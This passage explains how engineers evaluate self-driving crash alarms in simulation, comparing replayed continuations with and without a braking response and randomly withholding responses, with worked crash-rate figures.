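Engineers can tell prevented crashes from false alarms by replaying them in simulation. They save the complete state of the simulation when the alarm sounds, including the positions of other road users and the memory of the driving software. They then run the simulation from that state twice, once with the response to the alarm and once without it.

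| Outcome without the response | Outcome with the response | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | The response prevented a crash |
| Crash | Crash | The alarm was correct, but the response failed |
| No crash | No crash | False alarm |
| No crash | Crash | The response caused a crash |

Engineers should repeat the simulation both with and without braking, because other road users may behave differently each time. If 14 of 20 continuations without braking end in a crash, and 3 of 20 with braking do, braking lowers the estimated crash risk from 70% to 15%. The simulated road users must be able to react to what the car does. If they only repeat recorded movements, a car behind may hit the braking car when a real driver would have slowed down, or a pedestrian may walk into a car that a real person would have avoided.

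Engineers could test the Munich and BMW handovers the same way, by recreating each situation, leaving the driving software in control and seeing whether the car crashes. That would show which handovers prevented a crash and which happened only because the driver was cautious.

Randomly withholding alarms is simpler because it does not require saving and restoring the simulation. At the first alarm in each simulated drive, the program randomly chooses whether the car responds. If the car is not to respond, the program must block later alarms for the same danger, or the car would brake a fraction of a second later.

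Suppose 400 drives set off an alarm. The program withholds the response in 200 of them, and 120 of those end in a crash, so about 60% of the alarms were correct. The response goes ahead in the other 200, and 30 of those end in a crash. The response therefore prevented about 45 crashes per 100 alarms, with a 95% margin of error of roughly eight. Replay usually needs fewer drives for the same precision, because it compares two continuations of the same situation.

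Randomly withholding emergency braking from real cars would endanger people, so the experiment should be run in simulation. On the road, engineers can run a new monitor silently while a person drives. But the driver may prevent a crash that the monitor correctly predicted, so engineers would still have to replay those moments in a simulator to find out whether the silent alarm was right.
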